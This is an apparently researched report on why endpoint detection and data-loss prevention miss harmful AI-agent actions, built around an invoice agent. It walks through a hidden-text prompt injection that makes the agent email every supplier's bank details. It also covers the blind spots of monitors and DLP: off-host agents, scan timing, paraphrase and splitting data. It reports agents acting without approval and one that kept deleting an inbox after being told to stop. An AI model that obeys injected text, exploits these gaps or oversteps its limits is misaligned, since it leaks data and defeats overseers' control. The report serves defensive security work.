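# Why endpoint detection and data-loss prevention do not contain AI agents, and the principle of least autonomy

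## How AI agents act, and what endpoint and data-loss tools were built to do

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors an organisation's computers for malicious behaviour and can stop a program or disconnect a machine from the network. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects what leaves the organisation, for instance by email or web upload, and blocks or reports content that matches a rule. These tools were designed to counter intruders, malicious programs and careless or dishonest employees.

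An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. It fits none of the descriptions above, and it usually works inside legitimate programs with a login that somebody deliberately gave it. It can still leak or destroy data, so security engineers have proposed controls that act on the agent itself. One of these is least autonomy, the principle that an agent should have only as much freedom to act without approval as its task needs.

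### The agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three parts: a connection to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools that act on the surroundings, such as a web browser, the file system or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet this definition.

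Suppose a company sets up an agent to answer its suppliers' questions about invoices. The agent runs on a computer in the finance department and has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Reads messages in the shared mailbox for suppliers | The mailbox login |
| query_invoices | Looks up invoices, payment dates and suppliers' bank details | A read-only database account |
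| send_mail | Sends a message from the company's address | The mailbox login |
| fetch_url | Retrieves a web page, such as a delivery-tracking page | The computer's internet access |

A supplier writes to ask when the company will pay invoice 4471. The run then goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, puts together the text that the model will receive: the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and whatever has happened so far.
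2. The model returns text that contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it asks for the newest message through read_mail.
3. The harness picks the request out of the text, applies any permission rules it has, and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the supplier's message, to the history and calls the model again.
5. The model asks for invoice 4471 through query_invoices, gets the payment date back in the same way, and asks for a reply through send_mail. The loop ends when the model returns text without a tool call, or when the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

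*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report by Liu from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, describes the same cycle and adds two jobs that the harness does during long runs. The harness shortens a history that has grown too large for the model to take in, and it stores the trajectory, the ordered record of everything the agent read and did. These jobs can conflict, because shortening the history loses detail that an investigator may need months later.

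The model only produces text. Nothing happens to the mailbox or the database until the harness runs a call, so several of the newer controls operate at that point. A shell weakens these controls, because a single call can start a program that does a great deal before returning to the harness. The supplier agent has no shell, so it can act only through calls to four tools.

### Credentials and the Model Context Protocol

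The mailbox and the database each require a login. In a careful design, the harness or the tool behind it holds the password or access token and attaches it when a call runs, while the model writes only the tool's name and arguments. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that a narrowly scoped credential limits the possible harm and that keeping the raw credential out of the agent's reach makes a stronger boundary. NVIDIA offers a product for this, but the reasoning holds without it, because a password that never enters the model's text cannot turn up in an email the model writes. Hiding the password does not prevent misuse, since the agent can still use send_mail to write to anyone.

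Many agents are less restricted. A coding agent on an employee's laptop typically runs with the employee's permissions, as Canale and Soulis point out, so it can usually open whatever the employee can.

Tools often reach the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The program that contains the agent is the MCP host. It connects to servers, each of which offers some tools, and it sends each server requests in a fixed format. Without its identifiers and version fields, a request from the supplier agent would look like this:

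```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_mail",
            "arguments": {"to": "accounts@supplier.example",
                          "subject": "Invoice 4471",
                          "body": "We will pay on 14 October."}}}
```

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of its 28 July 2026 version, developers download the main software kits close to half a billion times a month, though automated builds inflate such counts. Canale and Soulis cite firmer evidence of adoption from a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. They also cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that tools that can change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

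Since the July version of the Model Context Protocol, the tool's name also travels in a header of the web request, so a network gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can detect a call to send_mail but cannot identify the recipient. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the information it needs. The server behind send_mail therefore cannot determine that the text it is about to send came from the invoice database a moment earlier. The protocol by itself also does not identify the person behind a request to the server, as the security consultant Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different*.

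A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can run remotely or on the user's machine, where it has the same privileges as the program that started it. For remote services, MCP's *Security Best Practices* forbid a server from accepting a token meant for another service and passing it along. One reason is that the destination service's audit trail would record the request under an identity other than that of the server that forwarded it.

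### Endpoint detection and response

An EDR product runs a sensor, a program with high privileges, on each laptop, desktop or server. The sensor records events as they happen: which programs start other programs and with what commands, which files change, and which network addresses each program contacts. Detection rules, on the machine or on a central server, compare these records with patterns typical of attacks. When a rule matches, the product alerts an analyst or responds automatically, for instance by killing the process or isolating the computer from the network. The White House (2021), in a memorandum on a government-wide EDR programme, described EDR as combining continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data with rules-based automated response and analysis. The Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)*, part of an international scheme for certifying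 security products, likewise has separate entries for the data a product collects and the alerts its server raises.

EDR was built to catch malware that nobody had catalogued yet. Traditional antivirus software relied on lists of known malicious files, so an attacker could evade it by altering a file. EDR monitors how programs behave instead. Two classic signs of malware, according to Canale and Soulis, are a document editor starting a shell and a process injecting code into another process. A word processor rarely needs to open a shell, so an alert on that event is usually worth investigating.

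The standard EDR response is also suited to malware. LSC's *3.10 Baseline for Security*, technology guidance from the body that funds civil legal aid in the United States, argues for EDR on the grounds that it counters spyware, ransomware and other malware by isolating an infected machine before the infection spreads. All of this depends on malicious programs behaving differently from legitimate ones. Where the difference is small, the people who tune the rules must choose between missed attacks and false positives (alerts or blocks on something harmless).

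### Data-loss prevention

A DLP product can inspect data only on the channels it monitors, usually outgoing email, web traffic, USB drives and printers. Many products also search stored files. On each channel, the software extracts the content and compares it with rules that an administrator has written or bought. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes one institution's program, which identifies protected data by predefined rules and then monitors how people use, send and store it.

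The simplest rules match patterns and keywords. An international bank account number, for example, has two letters for the country, two check digits and then up to thirty letters and digits, so software can find candidates by their shape and use the check digits to discard most accidental matches. Other rules compare outgoing files with fingerprints of known confidential documents. An administrator can also set a threshold so that a list of two hundred account numbers triggers the rule but an invoice containing one does not. When a rule is triggered, the product blocks the transfer, holds it for review, warns the sender or only writes a report.

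According to Liu and Kuhn's *Data Loss Prevention*, companies want data-loss prevention products because a typical enterprise sends and receives millions of emails a day, far too many for anyone to read. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *What is Data Loss Prevention (DLP)?* gives the threats as accidental leaks and deliberate exfiltration, which means stealing data by moving it out. An employee might leak data by attaching the wrong spreadsheet to an email, or exfiltrate it by mailing the customer list home before joining a competitor. In both cases, recognisable content crosses a channel that the company has chosen to monitor.

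### Three ways an agent does harm

An agent can be hijacked through prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives everything, for example the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and a supplier's email, as one body of text, and nothing in the model reliably separates instructions from the material it is working on.

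Suppose that the email about invoice 4471 also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background below the signature, to collect all suppliers' bank details and send them to an outside address. A person who opens the email does not notice it, but the harness passes the text to the model without the colour, so the instruction looks like any other line. If the model follows it, the agent uses the company's credentials and the tools the company gave it to retrieve every supplier's bank details with query_invoices and send the list with send_mail. It then answers the question about invoice 4471 as usual.

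How often injection attacks succeed depends on the model, the tools and the wording. Liu cites InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, in which attackers compromised an agent built on GPT-4 in 24% of cases, and in nearly twice as many with more forceful wording. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate for current models. Liu's more durable point is that no single mitigation is enough.

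**Mistakes.** An agent can also do damage without an attacker. For example, it might confuse two suppliers with similar names and send one of them the other's payment history. Such errors are more likely in longer runs. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance of a run of *n* steps without any error is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. For a fixed average error rate, this chance falls more slowly when errors cluster, because more runs have no errors, although Liu, who uses this calculation, says it falls faster. The formula also ignores agents that notice and correct their errors, so it illustrates a tendency and is not a forecast.

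**Exceeding its scope.** The agent may also pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody authorised. Liu describes agents that are told to write a plan and wait for approval, but carry out the plan without waiting. In another case, an agent built on OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. Liu draws partly on practitioners' experience, which shows that this behaviour occurs but not how often. NVIDIA's teams cite reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, all from a few weeks in the summer of 2026, of agents that went beyond their intended boundaries. Those agents ran with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often an office agent would do the same.

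The supplier agent could overreach in a modest way. When a supplier reports a change of bank account, the agent, trying to be thorough, might use fetch_url to submit the old and new account numbers to a free checking service on the web. This would send confidential data outside the company in the URL. A filter that searches incoming email for malicious instructions would find none in this case or in the case of the confused names.

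### Older ideas about access

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when many people began to share one machine. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user, and called this the biggest complication for a machine that many people can access. They set out eight design principles, two of which underlie most proposals for controlling agents.

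Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder saw its main purpose as limiting the damage from an accident or error. Applied to the supplier agent, the rule would remove fetch_url if nobody needs delivery tracking. It would also restrict query_invoices to the supplier whose question the agent is answering, which would prevent the theft of the whole list. But the agent must still read mail, look up invoices and send replies to do its job, so any harm that needs only those permissions remains possible.

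Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The "always allow" button in many agent products is a shortcut of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder also preferred fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses any access that the rules don't expressly permit. An omission in the rules then blocks something useful, which people notice, instead of opening a security hole they may miss.

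Security engineers call a component that enforces such checks a reference monitor. Programs must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple hardware example. A register holds the lowest memory address that a program may use and the size of the program's memory area. A circuit on the path to memory checks every address against those two values, which only a privileged supervisor program may change. The user's program cannot bypass the circuit. NVIDIA's teams apply the same standard to agents when they reject any control that an agent can decline to invoke. An instruction that forbids the agent to email bank details does not meet this standard, because it works only if the model complies. A policy gate, which is a fixed check outside the model on every tool call, can meet it.

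A reference monitor can still approve a harmful request if the request comes from a program with the right permissions. Schneider describes a confused deputy as such a program that has been tricked into misusing its authority on an attacker's behalf. For example, a compiler might have permission to write to the computer centre's billing file. A user who lacks that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The operating system allows the write because the compiler has permission.

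A form of this problem arises in MCP because some servers connect all their clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. After a user has approved that identity once, the outside service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip the approval step next time. An attacker can then register their own client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the approval step, and the resulting authorisation goes to the attacker. To prevent this, MCP's guidance calls for the server to obtain the user's consent separately for each client.

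The compiler also has a clean fix. When it opens a file that a user has named, it should use that user's permissions instead of its own. This fix is hard to apply to the supplier agent. Whoever wrote the hidden line has no right to see the bank details, so a query made on that person's behalf should fail. But the harness keeps the company's instructions and the hidden line in the same history, and nothing in the call to query_invoices shows which of them prompted it.

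## What endpoint detection sees of an agent

An endpoint sensor usually has no record even of the call to query_invoices, because it monitors programs but not their tool calls. While the supplier agent answers the question about invoice 4471, a sensor on the finance computer can record that a Python program is running under a certain login, has an encrypted connection to the company hosting the model, and contacts the mail server, the database and the mail server again. The supplier's message and the payment date travel inside those connections, where the sensor normally cannot read them.

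A company might use endpoint detection records to find agents that nobody approved, or to notice when an approved agent is doing the wrong thing. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows laptops and tested it in November 2026, but they studied only how to find unapproved agents.

### Why agents resemble developers' tools

Many ordinary programs on a developer's computer behave like an agent, which keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages. The command npm install, which adds a JavaScript package to a project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and starts a shell to run their installation scripts. Build systems and test runners start shells all day. An administrator's script may call a web service and then run commands based on the reply.

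Commercial agents also tend to run inside legitimate, signed programs, such as the VS Code component that runs extensions, or an interpreter like python.exe. The signature identifies the interpreter's publisher but not the script it is running. A rule against interpreters that start shells would therefore flag the editor along with the agent.

Network traffic gives few clues that an agent is running. Many model providers sit behind content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites, and a relay can hide a provider behind an unfamiliar domain name. An agent that runs its model on the same machine may produce no outside traffic. A home-made agent can also finish within seconds, before a periodic scan starts.

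Canale and Soulis add that detection engines look for malicious behaviour, whereas an agent does what its user asked, with the user's permissions. They think the useful question is whether the company has authorised the tool. This is reasonable when an employee installs a coding assistant in good faith, but it does not account for agents hijacked through prompt injection.

### The behavioural-twin argument

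Canale and Soulis describe what an observer can record about a running program *p* as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first term, β(p), is behaviour, which covers which processes start which others, what happens to files, and the number, timing and volume of network connections. The second, ι(p), is identity, meaning any text that names a piece of software or a service, such as a publisher, package or host name. Generic names like cmd.exe count as behaviour because they show what kind of program is running, not which product it belongs to.

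Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For example, one script contacts a model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. A second script is identical except that it contacts a public index of software packages instead of the model. The second script is ordinary automation, yet it starts the same processes and makes connections at the same times.

Let *f* be any detector that depends only on β. Its input is the same for both programs, so f(a) = f(b). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector must either miss *a* or raise a false alarm on *b*.

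Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, and the proof is one line. Its practical importance depends on how much a detector includes in β and how closely real automation matches real agents. A model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, which gives the traffic a recognisable shape, and an agent often runs its next command just after an answer ends. A detector could use both features without knowing the name of any service. AgentPrint, a study they cite, identified agents from recordings of their encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. That method needs a recording point on the network and models trained for the purpose. Canale and Soulis did not test a detector of this kind and leave a stronger behavioural detector to future work, so their experiment is evidence only against simple behavioural rules.

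### What the bench found

The program Agent Detector uses both behaviour and identity to detect agents. Its main rule matches any process that is connected to a known model service and has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes. It recognises these services from a catalogue of 184 host names and address ranges. It also checks installed software and configuration files. It shows the user a notice but doesn't block anything.

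The test bench consisted of 24 cases on one Windows 11 laptop:

- **Twelve synthetic agents.** Most of them contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, so that no model ever answered, and sent a harmless command to an open shell each time. Others used a simulated local model, drove a web browser or worked intermittently.
- **Three AI components.** These were a program that loaded a model-running library, an MCP server without an agent, and a script that called a model but had no tools.
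- **Nine benign workloads.** Three were twins of agents in the bench. Five were developers' tasks, such as npm install and a software build. The last was a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting naming a model service.

Canale and Soulis ran the bench five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times as administrator. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The first looked for the file names of known AI products. The second, the "interpreter rule", flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had a connection on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic) and a shell among its descendant processes. The third, the "any-process rule", applied the same test to all programs.

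The table shows the results with an ordinary user's rights. Each result is the outcome that occurred in most of the five runs. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged. Both measures exclude the AI components.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Precision | Recall |
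|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install, but missed the agent with a local model and the agent that drove a browser. The interpreter rule also missed an agent that ran under a renamed copy of Node.js. Outside the test cases, on the same laptop, the any-process rule correctly flagged the coding agent Claude Code, but also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop program.

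Agent Detector's perfect score should be treated with caution, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Two of its twelve detections succeeded in only three of the five runs. An earlier version had wrongly flagged the version-control loop, and a later one had missed all four agents whose providers use shared networks. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults after the bench exposed them, so those five cases are no longer independent tests. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's precision (0.74 to 1.00) overlaps the interpreter rule's (0.39 to 0.91). Precision would also change with the number of twins in the bench, which the researchers chose.

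Timing was Agent Detector's main weakness. It scans once an hour in production, but on the bench it scanned within seconds of each agent's start. With administrator's rights on the main bench, it found 11 of the 12 agents but missed the intermittent one in all five runs. The researchers attribute this result to how the regular schedules of the scans and the agent's calls lined up. In a separate test, they ran an intermittent agent for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random moments. The agent had an open connection at 18 of those scans, and Agent Detector reported it at 15, or 38% of the 40.

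Agent Detector can also stop recognising a connection that is still open. Windows briefly stores which name belongs to which network address, and Agent Detector uses these entries to identify providers on shared networks. Once an entry expires, it can no longer link the open connection to a model. The researchers followed connections to four such providers for six minutes, three times each. Agent Detector recognised the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open.

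An EDR sensor runs continuously, so it need not share this weakness. Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, can log each name lookup along with the program that made it, and Canale and Soulis note that EDR products offer similar records. A rule for programs that look up a model service and then start a shell would catch many short-lived agents, but Canale and Soulis did not test such a rule or any commercial EDR product. Their results support only the conclusion that rules based solely on the structure of processes and connections are a poor way to find agents, and that the name of the remote service helps a great deal when the detector can obtain it.

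### When an approved agent does the wrong thing

Agent Detector can separate an agent from its twin because they contact different services. That difference disappears once the company has approved the agent and wants to know whether it is behaving properly. Canale and Soulis do not examine this problem, although their notation fits it.

In run *r*, the supplier agent looks up a payment date and sends it to the supplier who asked. In run *s*, it confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends one of them the other's payment date. Both runs use the same program, login, model provider, database and mail server, so ι(r) = ι(s). Each run makes one query and sends one short email, so β(r) and β(s) can also be equal. If they are, every detector that depends only on β and ι must give f(r) = f(s). The runs differ in the arguments of the tool calls, which a sensor that records processes and connections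 does not collect.

Stealing the bank details through the hidden line would leave slightly more evidence, because the agent would send one extra message and retrieve more data than usual from the database. A sensor that measures traffic could record the increase. But the agent may also make many queries on a busy morning, or look up a long payment history for a legitimate reason. An attacker who asked for one supplier's details at a time could keep each run within the normal range. Some software looks for such differences by scoring how unusual a sequence of actions is, but it too has to trade misses against false positives.

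If the agent submits account numbers to a free checking service through fetch_url, the sensor can record a host name that the agent has never contacted before. This record is useful to an investigator and could justify an alert. But the agent also uses fetch_url to track deliveries, so every new courier would trigger the same alert unless the company kept a list of permitted sites.

PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives a similar example from finance. An agent that pays a vendor twice uses a real login, and the payment looks to security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task. An accounting system that rejects duplicate invoice numbers could still stop the second payment, because it has the invoice number and the payment history, which the endpoint sensor lacks.

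### Places the sensor does not reach

A sensor on a laptop covers only that laptop. Canale and Soulis mention GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests on GitHub's infrastructure and leaves no trace on the developer's computer. In their tests, all four detectors missed an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine that comes with Windows, because its processes and connections do not appear in Windows' tables. Containers and other virtual machines can hide an agent in the same way. A company can install another sensor inside machines it controls, but generally not on a provider's servers.

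Tools on remote servers create a related gap even when the agent runs on the laptop. Suppose a coding agent asks a remote MCP server to delete a customer database. The laptop's sensor can record the connection, but the deletion happens elsewhere, and only the remote service has a record of what the tool did. Microsoft therefore offers separate monitoring for agents on its own and some other companies' cloud platforms, though the features vary by platform.

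### What EDR still does well

EDR is still useful for its original purposes when an agent is involved. If injected text causes a coding agent to download and run ransomware, the ransomware encrypts files just as it would if a person had started it, so the existing detection rules apply. They also apply when an agent injects code into another process.

CrowdStrike reports significant growth in the detection leads that agents trigger. CrowdStrike sells EDR software, and a lead is only a reason for an analyst to look closer, but the report is evidence that endpoint sensors register some of what agents do.

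EDR products also guard themselves against tampering. Microsoft says its EDR product, Defender, blocks unauthorised changes to the setting that controls its protection for agents. But Canale and Soulis write that an endpoint detector cannot withstand a determined local administrator, and an agent running with administrator rights has the same power. They recommend removing those rights from ordinary users and raising an alert when a computer stops sending its regular reports.

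The standard EDR responses also work on an agent once someone knows which process is at fault. If the agent shares that process with an editor or another program the employee needs, the response disrupts that program too.

### The vendors' reply

Security companies have a commercial interest in describing older EDR as inadequate. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) argues that agents, extensions and scripts often escape traditional controls, but it gives no measurements and promotes a product called Agentic Endpoint Security. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026), which announces new features for Microsoft Defender, says that most security teams "can't see this activity at all". Both companies propose to collect more data on the endpoint, so the problem they describe is a lack of data about agents, which a better sensor could reduce.

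Microsoft (2026) began offering agent discovery in May with OpenClaw and let administrators block the common ways it runs. By June, Defender could discover more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, according to Shteinberg. The feature is still in preview. It works from a list of supported products, so a home-made agent like the one that answers suppliers would not appear in the inventory.

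Microsoft defines an agent in this inventory as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type. If one employee runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists a single agent. That entry shows that the employee uses Claude Code, but it does not distinguish a careful run from a harmful one. Defender also maps the resources that the user's account can reach. Shteinberg shows a ChatGPT desktop program linked to an Amazon cloud account, and through that account to stored files and an encryption key. The map helps estimate the blast radius, meaning how much could be damaged or exposed if the agent misused everything it can reach.

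**Inspecting the agent loop.** Microsoft Defender's runtime protection obtains information that ordinary process monitoring lacks. Some harnesses offer hooks, fixed points at which another program can inspect what the agent is doing and interrupt it. Defender uses these hooks to scan text for prompt injection when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns its result. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the contents of a secrets file to an outside address, and Defender stops the agent before any data leaves.

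Such a scan could catch the hidden line in the supplier's email, because read_mail would return it, but the scan could not catch a mix-up of two suppliers. The company's home-made harness would also need suitable hooks and support from Defender. So far Microsoft supports two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line program. According to Microsoft's *Configure AI agent runtime protection*, the feature is available only on computers that receive test versions of Defender's updates. In *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, the independent analyst Miller (2026) judged that Defender protects a "narrow but important range" of agents.

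CrowdStrike (2026) announced a similar product, Falcon Guardian, on 1 September. It is meant to find agents, block unapproved ones, and link each prompt and tool call to the resulting activity on the computer. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) identifies enforcement as the main addition to an older product. CrowdStrike's announcement describes agents' behaviour as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". If so, the product's advantage must come from the prompts and tool calls, because the activity on the computer would look normal. Neither this announcement nor Shteinberg's includes a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so neither shows how well the products work.

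**Stopping agents.** CrowdStrike added an AI Kill Switch on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. An administrator can use it to end a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network. EDR products could already kill a process, but the switch ties these actions to a particular agent. The launch version did less than the headlines suggested, since CrowdStrike says the agent is stopped "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point for traffic between agents and models.

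A person must still decide to use the switch. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Parnes has a commercial interest too, but the supplier example supports this point. Stealing the bank details takes two tool calls, and an administrator who reads an alert a minute later cannot recall the email. The switch would be more useful against an agent that keeps deleting files for an hour.

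Some competitors try to remove the delay. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a threshold. The product's usefulness depends on whether the score drops that low before the agent does damage, and on how often harmless agents are stopped.

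### What companies report doing

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, 11% said their organisation automatically blocks the action, 38% said the action needs a person's approval, and 24% said it must be logged. Token Security, which sells controls for agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The association's analysts interpreted the answers.

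PYMNTS cites these figures to support the claim that most companies have no automatic way to stop an agent. The survey does not quite show this, because it covers what companies do, not what their software could do. Holding an action until somebody approves it can also prevent harm. But all three responses require the company to notice that the agent has exceeded its scope. In the same survey, 68% were highly confident in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year.

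A separate study, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) puts the sample at 228 professionals. If the supplier agent and the finance clerks share one mailbox login, for example, the mail server's log shows the same account whether a clerk or the agent sent the bank details.

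## What data-loss prevention misses when an agent handles the data

A DLP product that checks outgoing mail reads the content of messages, which endpoint sensors and mail server logs don't normally record. If the supplier agent tried to email two hundred bank account numbers to a stranger, a rule for account numbers could hold the message, just as it could if a clerk had written it. Leaks get past DLP when the agent changes the text so that no rule matches, sends it by a path that nobody monitors, or sends ordinary-looking text to the wrong recipient.

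### What each matching method needs

A data-loss prevention rule for international bank account numbers fires only if the number appears in something close to its usual form and its check digits are valid. To check them, the software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11, and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid account number leaves a remainder of 1. For example, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 becomes 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves 1. Changing any single digit changes the remainder, and only about one in 97 random strings in the right format passes the test.

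A data-loss prevention rule that validates check digits is precise, but it has nothing to test if the agent writes that a supplier "has moved its account to a bank in Cyprus". Rules can also flag harmless numbers that have no check digits, because the meaning of those numbers depends on the sentence. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) includes a test set in which the same twelve digits belong to a payment card in one sentence and count the pen strokes in an artwork in another.

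The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short value that software computes from a file's contents. It matches only exact copies, because changing even one character produces a different hash. Products that tolerate some editing hash short, overlapping runs of words and trigger when an outgoing text contains enough of those runs. For databases, a product can hash individual fields and trigger when, say, a supplier's name and account number from the same row appear together.

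An agent rarely needs to copy a document word for word. Suppose a confidential note contains the sentence "Payments to Hartmann GmbH are on hold pending the fraud review opened on 3 September." The agent writes to another supplier, "We have paused paying Hartmann while we look into possible fraud." The sentences have no two consecutive words in common, so a fingerprint based on runs of words doesn't match the message, even though it reveals the payment hold and the suspected fraud.

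*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tracks how text moves through an agent. To measure how much two texts overlap, it finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. This works when the model copies an email address or a password. In one of the paper's examples, the model rewrites an injected instruction and the overlap becomes too small to trigger a detection, but a comparison of meaning still links the two versions. Such a comparison could also link the agent's sentence to the note about Hartmann, but it could equally link the note to a newspaper report on the same fraud, which anyone may forward. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity checks on instructions that agents pass to one another, concludes that a detector needs policy information as well as the text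 to decide whether reuse was authorised.

**Document labels.** An employee or a program labels a file as confidential, the office software stores the label with the file, and the DLP product blocks any attachment that has the label, without needing to analyse the text. When an agent summarises the file in an email, the harness usually passes only the text to the model, so the email has no label. The rows that query_invoices returns may never have had one. A label would help only if the harness copied it to whatever the model wrote.

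A trained classifier is a statistical model that uses examples to recognise types of text, such as contracts or medical notes. It scores each text and flags those above a set threshold. It can recognise a contract that nobody has fingerprinted, and it tolerates some rewording, but it needs enough text that resembles its training examples. One line about Hartmann gives it little text to classify. Its accuracy may also be modest. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested OpenAI's privacy-filter model on only 100 synthetic texts and found that it detected 63% of the personal data, while 38% of what it flagged was wrong.

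### Measurements on reworded text

Several research groups have tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, which combines patterns with software that recognises names. It does very well on data in fixed formats. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that Presidio detected every US social security number and internet address, even in unfamiliar kinds of text. A large language model had the best overall score in the same test but missed 22.3% of people's names in the unfamiliar text. Replacing patterns with a language model would therefore be a mistake for account numbers and similar data.

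The results reverse when the text does not state the data outright. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 2% of the items that appeared only in part and 7% of those that were disguised. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures for the most sensitive items are uncertain because agreement on which items belonged in that group was weak after correcting for chance.

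The closest evidence on text that agents themselves write comes from El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*. They gave agents 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. In the median task, the agent could see 29 sensitive fields but needed only three. Some of the sensitive values were unique markers, some were fake but correctly formatted identifiers, and others were facts in ordinary prose. The researchers then compared ways of detecting leaks on 1,000 segments of text:

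- A search for the unique markers found 8% of the leaks, with no false positives.
- Adding patterns for social security numbers, card numbers, diagnostic codes and other structured identifiers raised this to 18%, with 0.2% false positives.
- A language model that judged whether the text revealed a sensitive fact found 92.6%, with 6.2% false positives.

The 18% does not measure how well a DLP product performs, because the researchers included facts that no pattern is meant to catch and did not test fingerprints of the source records. The judge's false-positive rate is also uncertain, since the paper gives a different figure, 4.8%, elsewhere. But the gap between 18% and 92.6% is far too large for these details to explain, and 82% of the leaks that the full system detected were semantic, such as paraphrases.

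A language model that compares meaning is therefore the obvious but incomplete remedy for rewording. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that such models tend to raise more false positives than rules do. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) report in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that paraphrase was the main cause of failure even for their own language-model checker.

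### Small messages and approved channels

A rule that flags emails containing two hundred or more account numbers won't catch an agent that sends one number in each of two hundred emails. In *Silent Egress* (2026), splitting stolen data over several web requests sharply reduced what any single request revealed, though it made the attack less reliable. A DLP product could instead count the account numbers each sender emails in a day, but an agent with a busy mailbox might reach two hundred through legitimate work.

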